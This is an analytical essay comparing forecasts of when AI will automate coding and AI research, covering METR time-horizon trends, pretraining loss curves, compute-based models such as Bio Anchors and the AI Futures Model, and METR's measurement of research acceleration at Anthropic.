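METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, has the numbers for a simple forecast. It gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes. It also gives three doubling times: 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. For thresholds, take a month of full-time work (167 hours) and a year (2,000 hours). The wait is

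doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

A work-month is 31 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.97 doublings. A work-year is 375 times that horizon, or 8.55 doublings.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | December 2027 |

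The two longer doubling times give dates from September 2027 to mid-2030. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the threshold is further away. METR estimates a post-2023 doubling time of between 107 and 161 days, which puts the date for the work-year threshold between May 2028 and September 2029.

Errors in the horizon or the threshold matter less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, more than a factor of four, but at 131 days per doubling, that range moves the dates only about four months later or five months earlier. A threshold ten times as high adds 14 months. Requiring more reliable work has a similar effect, because METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon were always a fifth of the 50% horizon, it would reach each threshold ten months later.

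*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the human timings. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, but allowing for uncertainty in the lengths never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the measured lengths of the long tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR's figures show.

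The choice of tasks had a larger effect. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which brings the projected date for a one-work-year time horizon forward by more than nine months. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

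All of these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. If the doubling time is 131 days until the end of 2026 and then returns to 196 days, the horizon reaches a work-year in December 2029, only about six months earlier than if growth had never sped up. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the horizon reaches a work-year in January 2028 and becomes infinite in June 2029. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. It also rejected an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing.

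The threshold is the weakest part of the forecast, because no measurement connects any particular horizon to general AI. A work-month is a reasonable guess at the point where AI could take over large parts of a software job, since much professional work comes in projects that last weeks or months. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

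METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some essential kind of work is a hundredth of its software horizon and doubles just as fast, it will reach a given threshold 2.4 years later if the doubling time is 131 days, or 3.6 years later if it is 196 days. A forecaster who treats a one-year software horizon as the arrival of general AI leaves out this delay.

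### Models that outrun the tasks

METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to show which row of the table is right. It put the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. By late that month, the 131-day trend implied a horizon of about 8.5 hours, and the 196-day trend about 7.3. The point estimate is well above both trends, but the interval contains both. The ends of the interval are about four doublings apart, which is about 17 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

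The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, so its 50% point depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. Of the 228 tasks in METR's set, only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. Timing people is expensive, since having three people complete a month-long task uses three months of skilled labour and yields one data point.

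METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A work-month is ten times that limit, and a work-year is 125 times. All the dates in the table therefore depend on extending the trend into a range that METR could not yet measure reliably.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports the main result, that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker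 at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models' weak judgement may improve more slowly than their coding. A choice of research direction, for instance, may take months to prove right or wrong. If judgement does improve more slowly, dates for general AI extrapolated from the software trend will be too early, and testing models on longer coding tasks won't correct the error.

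### The acceleration of 2024

The doubling time shortens from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting year moves later, which suggests that growth has sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one data point and repeated. This is a stricter test than looking for the closest fit, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

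On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and the mathematics index), progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

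The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use external tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, so the speedup may not be general.

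In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the ECI and the time horizon have different units. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026, in the running comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers this period. According to Cotra's summary of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress at the company was about twice as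 fast as in the year before.

OpenAI's models set the trend after the first change and Anthropic's after the second. If each company sped up once, the best models did not accelerate twice to reach four times the original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. AI helping to write its own successors could hardly explain the 2024 change, because coding agents were not yet good enough.

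The forecast depends on what caused the speedup. A company that raises reinforcement learning from a small share of its training to a large one gets a burst of progress, but it cannot increase that share forever. Progress might return to its earlier pace, as in the example where the doubling time goes back to 196 days. If AI's own contribution to research caused the speedup, there would be more reason to expect the faster pace to continue or increase.

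### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

The latest break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the company's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

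OpenAI has also offered a threshold: it expects further transformative capabilities as the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. The table projects three rates of decline from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 in mid-November 2026.

| Rate of decline | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.041 a year (average since GPT-4) | May 2028 | November 2028 |
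| 0.022 a year (2022 to February 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 |

OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. Extrapolating from that model makes the dates about two months earlier at the fastest rate and 16 months earlier at the slowest.

Choosing among these rates requires knowing why the loss began falling faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that public information explains most of the change. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply the improvements it had accumulated and use computing power it had already acquired. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training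 run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the default that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the rate since February includes progress that belongs to earlier years. The average rate since GPT-4 would then be a better guide, and at that rate the loss would reach 0.70 in 2028. The decline would also slow once OpenAI had used up the backlog. The unreleased model shows no slowdown so far, but it may still be benefiting from the backlog.

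Mowshowitz likewise notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. He also mentions two doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments when it introduced GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this; and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

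Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, provides a partial check. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a decline of about 0.02 a year. Released models have since improved at roughly the same rate, with Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model in November, at 0.237. An unreleased model had reached 0.225, also by November. If the series ends with that model, the decline since April is about twice as fast as before, but part of the difference comes from comparing an unreleased model with released ones.

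Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies use different texts, so their losses are not directly comparable, but each curve can be compared with its own past. METR says the change is clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if gw's explanation is right, because a company without a backlog would have no sudden catch-up.

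Faster improvement in loss does not necessarily mean equally fast improvement in what models can do. The table lists the figures 机器之心 reported for OpenAI's losses alongside those it reported for scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
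| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much worse score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, although their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan's explanation is that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Anyone tracking only OpenAI's loss would have missed almost all of the acceleration in 2024.

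The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they turn additional written output into better answers. This skill can raise benchmark scores even if the loss stays the same, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on it and how much on lower loss. The researchers present this as a possible explanation. It would account for both mismatches, but forecasters would then have no fixed rate for converting lower loss into capability.

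The loss could also become less useful if companies adopt it as a safety limit. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a developer could easily make its measured loss worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. The published curve might then flatten while capability continued to rise.

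## Models built on computing power and research effort

Some forecasters model the causes of AI progress instead of extending a trend, to allow for changes such as a stalled supply of chips or AI taking over part of the research. They estimate how much computing power and research effort go into AI, how fast both will grow, and how much progress they produce, then calculate when AI will reach a stated level. A reader who disagrees with the date can look for the estimate that led to it and change it.

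These models usually measure progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report became known as Bio Anchors because it uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation such AI would require.

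Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she spread her probability over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and reserved some for the possibility that no amount would be enough. She then assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement at a steady rate, while the largest training run would keep growing as chips got cheaper and companies spent more. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when the largest training run meets the requirement, and her median date for this was 2050.

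The forecast date depends on how much computation general AI is assumed to require. Davidson, whose 2023 report built on Cotra's, guessed that it would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run by then had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Ignoring algorithmic gains since 2020, effective compute still had to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude, which would take 23 years, until 2046, at half an order of magnitude a year. If the true requirement is 10³¹, growth at the same rate would take 13 years, until 2036. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two years, but an estimate based on a comparison with brains could be wrong by many factors of ten.

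### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report keeps Cotra's probabilities for the training requirement but drops the assumption of steady trends. In his model, research spending drives progress in chips and algorithms, and spending rises as AI becomes more valuable. AI also does part of the research before it can do all of it.

To include that partial automation, Davidson needed to know how capable AI would be on the way to general AI. He estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI at the 20% mark, where his takeoff begins. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

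The evidence on the size of this gap is weak and mixed. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of a language model takes about ten times the training computation, since a larger model also needs more data. If a chimpanzee-level system could do less than 20% of human tasks, ten times more computation might cover the whole gap. But AI has strengths, such as memory and constant attention, that could let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Language models already seemed likely to need about 10,000 times more training to master some benchmarks than others.

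Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates can therefore be added. With human investment alone, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest run used most of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, growth of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Modelling human research more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the work cut it to five.

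Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median interval fell to about three years, with 80% of the results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. One reason is that the inputs constrain each other. If general AI needs little computation, the gap below that requirement can't span many orders of magnitude. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

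The median date for general AI in the simulations is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same training requirements. Davidson attributes the difference to higher maximum spending, help from AI in research, and the possibility that running many copies of a system could make up for its weaknesses. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave 2040 with his preferred settings, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With updated inputs, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

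That sensitivity is useful because new measurements of growth can correct the forecast, but they don't test the model's structure. Davidson assumes that with enough computation, people could have trained general AI using roughly the ideas of 2020, and he leaves out any shortage of training data. If general AI requires a new kind of algorithm, no growth rate for effective compute will give the right date.

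Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the feedback further into the economy. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type that economists also use to study climate change. It combines models of AI development, automation and economic growth, and it calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. As AI automates more work, output grows and investors can pay for more chips, which lead to better AI. Adjustment costs slow this loop by making rapid expansion expensive. GATE is mainly meant for comparing economic scenarios, but the AI Futures Project reports that the model's median settings give a date of 2034 for general AI.

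### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

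This model used METR's time horizon instead of the human brain. In its simpler version, the horizon for 80% success started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double the first time. The forecasters gave 45% weight to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the remaining weight to a constant doubling time. They then shortened the forecast time to allow for AI speeding up research, so progress accelerated even in the constant case.

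In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was the accelerating curve. Before any speedup from AI research, the formula is

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − qt/T₀)^p

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, and q is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The exponent p depends only on q and is about 6.6 when q is 0.1. The equation dA/dt = kA^r produces the same kind of hyperbola, with r at about 1.15. The horizon becomes infinite after time T₀/q, which is 45 months with the group's settings.

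Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs appears in T₀/q. titotal pointed out that AI could start with a horizon of one nanosecond, need one of a trillion years, and still reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

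The curve also makes realistic disagreements about the threshold seem unimportant. Two of the forecasters set very different thresholds: Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. On the accelerating curve, AI reaches these thresholds after about 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months. With a constant doubling time, AI would reach them more than two years apart.

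Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025. They agreed that the infinity point depends only on the doubling time and the rate of shortening, but said that the starting horizon shouldn't be lowered without also changing the doubling time. In their view, doublings get easier because of what AI can already do, so AI with a much shorter horizon should also be improving more slowly. In the growth equation, they would hold k fixed, while titotal's test holds the current growth rate fixed.

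If the group's rule for doublings holds all the way back, AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 160 years to reach 15 minutes. A fourfold error in the starting horizon would move the date by about 11 months.

The reply is convincing about the nanosecond test, but the date still depends on T₀/q, and the original model set q to 10% in every accelerating run. Counting from April 2025, a q of 10% puts the infinity point in January 2029, while 5% puts it in October 2032 and 15% in October 2027. There was little evidence for choosing among these values. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

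The group therefore relies mainly on theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that a superintelligent AI would beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, and the curve must accelerate at some point to reach infinity. They add that long projects mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to another. Going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one might then take less improvement than going from one minute to two.

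Neither argument establishes how soon the acceleration starts or how strong it is. titotal calculated that under the group's settings, the horizon would eventually grow from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, and asked what could change enough in that time to cause such growth. The supply of chips, data and researchers would hardly change.

The critique also exposed a bug. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated a gain from AI tools of only 3% to 30%. The code raised the research speed from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times normal in equal percentage steps, which made it 3.06 times normal at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply those steps only to the part of the speed above 1, which gives 1.87 times normal. Correcting the bug moved the median date by nine months.

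Together, the corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and a few smaller ones by the group moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider such revisions normal in a young field and think a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but the forecast needs a wider range of dates than the simulations produce, because correcting the model moved the median by more than two years.

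### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

In December 2025, the group replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

The calculation starts with METR's trend, which relates time horizons to release dates. The model estimates how much effective compute developers had at each date and plots time horizon against effective compute instead of date. The forecaster extends this curve to the horizon an Automated Coder would need and reads off the effective compute required. The forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows, so slower growth in chips or staff makes the forecast later.

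Extending the curve requires two judgements. The first is how much less effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs than the one before. Lifland's median estimate is 8% less. The second is how long the horizon must be. In December, Kokotajlo thought an 80% horizon of three years would be enough, while Lifland estimated about 130 years. Much of the difference comes from Lifland's allowance for the gap between tidy test tasks and real work at an AI company.

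Next, the model estimates what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The share follows an S-shaped curve that passes through an estimate of how much AI helps today and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder. Human coders concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do yet. Because one kind of coding is a poor substitute for another, these remaining tasks limit how fast the whole project can go.

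Coding is only part of AI research. The model combines it with the computing power available for experiments, so a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for results. It also includes research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. Together these determine research effort R, which improves software efficiency S:

dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β)

This is Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, and β again measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Multiplying S by training computation gives effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next, completing the feedback loop.

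After the Automated Coder, the same equations project progress to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and then to superintelligence. By that stage, experiments are the bottleneck, so extra coding helps little and the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs, improving taste alone makes each doubling of research speed faster than the last. In his median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

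As in Davidson's model, each simulation draws different inputs, so the result is a distribution of dates. The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December, both predicted a later arrival for the Automated Coder than the model did, mainly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by 2032, and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

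A distribution this lopsided has several reasonable central dates. The most likely single year can be much earlier than the median, and running the model with every input at its median can give a third date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers for comparing the most likely year from the old forecast with medians from the new one. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035.

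New evidence about AI accounted for little of that delay. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. It attributes about one year to each of three other changes: slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and revised estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows. The old model contained an assumption its designers hadn't noticed, that software improvements never get harder to find.

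### The updates of April and August 2026

Four months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved its forecasts earlier in response to new data. It switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

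The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the method as well as the inputs. The group admits that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It also acknowledges strong disagreement about how much the horizon should accelerate, which can produce vastly different dates.

It therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers:

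wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1 means no gain from AI, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If present uplift were 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest possible value, the date would be about two years later.

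The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI automates more coding. The table shows how the forecasters' dates for an Automated Coder changed, including their own adjustments. The ranges in brackets run from a 10% to a 90% chance of arrival.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
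| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and much of the same evidence, yet they disagree by more than two years on the median and by 40 years on the date by which an Automated Coder is 90% likely.

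The model doesn't treat training data separately, so a data shortage could delay an Automated Coder beyond the forecast date. It also leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which could shorten the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. In August, the group added the time needed to train new models after each software improvement, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. The group also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would make them too early.

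### A simpler model and the most important inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and data can pin down only some of them. In February 2026, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to find out how many it needs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his version, which has eight parameters and no time horizon:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

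S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can put all their time into the other 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

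Kwa deliberately left superhuman research taste and any built-in acceleration of the time horizon out of his model, but his median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone intentionally slows it.

This shows that an early date doesn't require the most controversial parts of the AI Futures Model. But Kwa took his inputs largely from other timelines models and from asking around, so his result isn't independent confirmation. He also says he probably can't test his model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The link between effective compute and automation is especially uncertain. In Kwa's range, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes about 4 to 67 times as much effective compute.

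The table ranks changes in inputs roughly by their effect. The changes come from different models and concern different milestones, so small differences in rank mean little. The figures for training computation and coding uplift follow from the worked examples above.

| Input | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the time horizon (AI Futures Model) | Different assumptions about how much easier each doubling gets | Automated Coder moves between 2028 and 2049 |
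| Growth of computing power and algorithms (Davidson's model) | Newer data | General AI moves from 2040 to around 2030 |
| Acceleration of the time horizon (Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs) | None | Automated Coder about 5 years later |
| Training computation required (Davidson's estimate) | Ten times as much | General AI about 2 years later |
| AI's help with research before full automation (AI 2027 model compared with its successor) | Smaller effect | Superhuman coder about 2 years later |
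| Present coding uplift (three-number model) | 1.04 instead of 2 | Automated Coder about 2 years later |
| Growing difficulty of software improvements, β (Kwa's model) | Raised to 0.9 | 99% automation in 2034 instead of 2032 |
| Growth of a company's computing power and staff (AI 2027 model compared with its successor) | Slower | Superhuman coder about 1 year later |
| Coding uplift required (three-number model) | 32 instead of 20 | Automated Coder 3 to 4 months later |
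| Labour's share in research progress (Kwa's model) | Anywhere from 12% to 35% | Little change |

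## Dating the takeoff from the measured speedup of AI research

The models in the last section all need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and their dates can move by years with that estimate. Measuring this speedup directly could put dates on a takeoff graph. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r above 1, it takes only two measurements. Suppose that feedback makes the percentage growth rate of capability rise by a factor s over T years. The time left until the singularity is then

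wait = T / (s − 1)

If growth has become twice as fast over the past year, the singularity is one year away, and if it has become 10% faster, ten years away. Neither k nor r appears in the formula because s already reflects their effect on the date. Capability wouldn't become infinite then, since each round of research takes some minimum time, but the date shows roughly when the curve would turn steep.

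The formula fails if something other than feedback sped up progress. A better training method, for example, could double the pace once without raising it further. A forecaster therefore has to know how much faster AI is improving and how much of the speedup AI itself caused. In November 2026, METR published estimates of both for Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The scores covered both released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models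 for free.

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

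The table shows the formula's results for these figures. The calculation treats the AECI as the logarithm of capability and assumes that feedback caused the whole increase over the year ending in October 2026.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Wait | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 7 months | May 2027 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 13 months | November 2027 |
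| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 2 years | October 2028 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 2.5 years | April 2029 |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 10 years | October 2036 |

These forecasts, which are not METR's own, show how much the date depends on a slope that METR had to estimate from about a year of scores. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and METR is unsure how well progress on them carries over to less tidy work.

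METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

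Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The reasons for the 80% guess are also missing, although that guess determines whether a feedback-based formula applies.

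Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Its finding is therefore less likely to come from wishful analysis.

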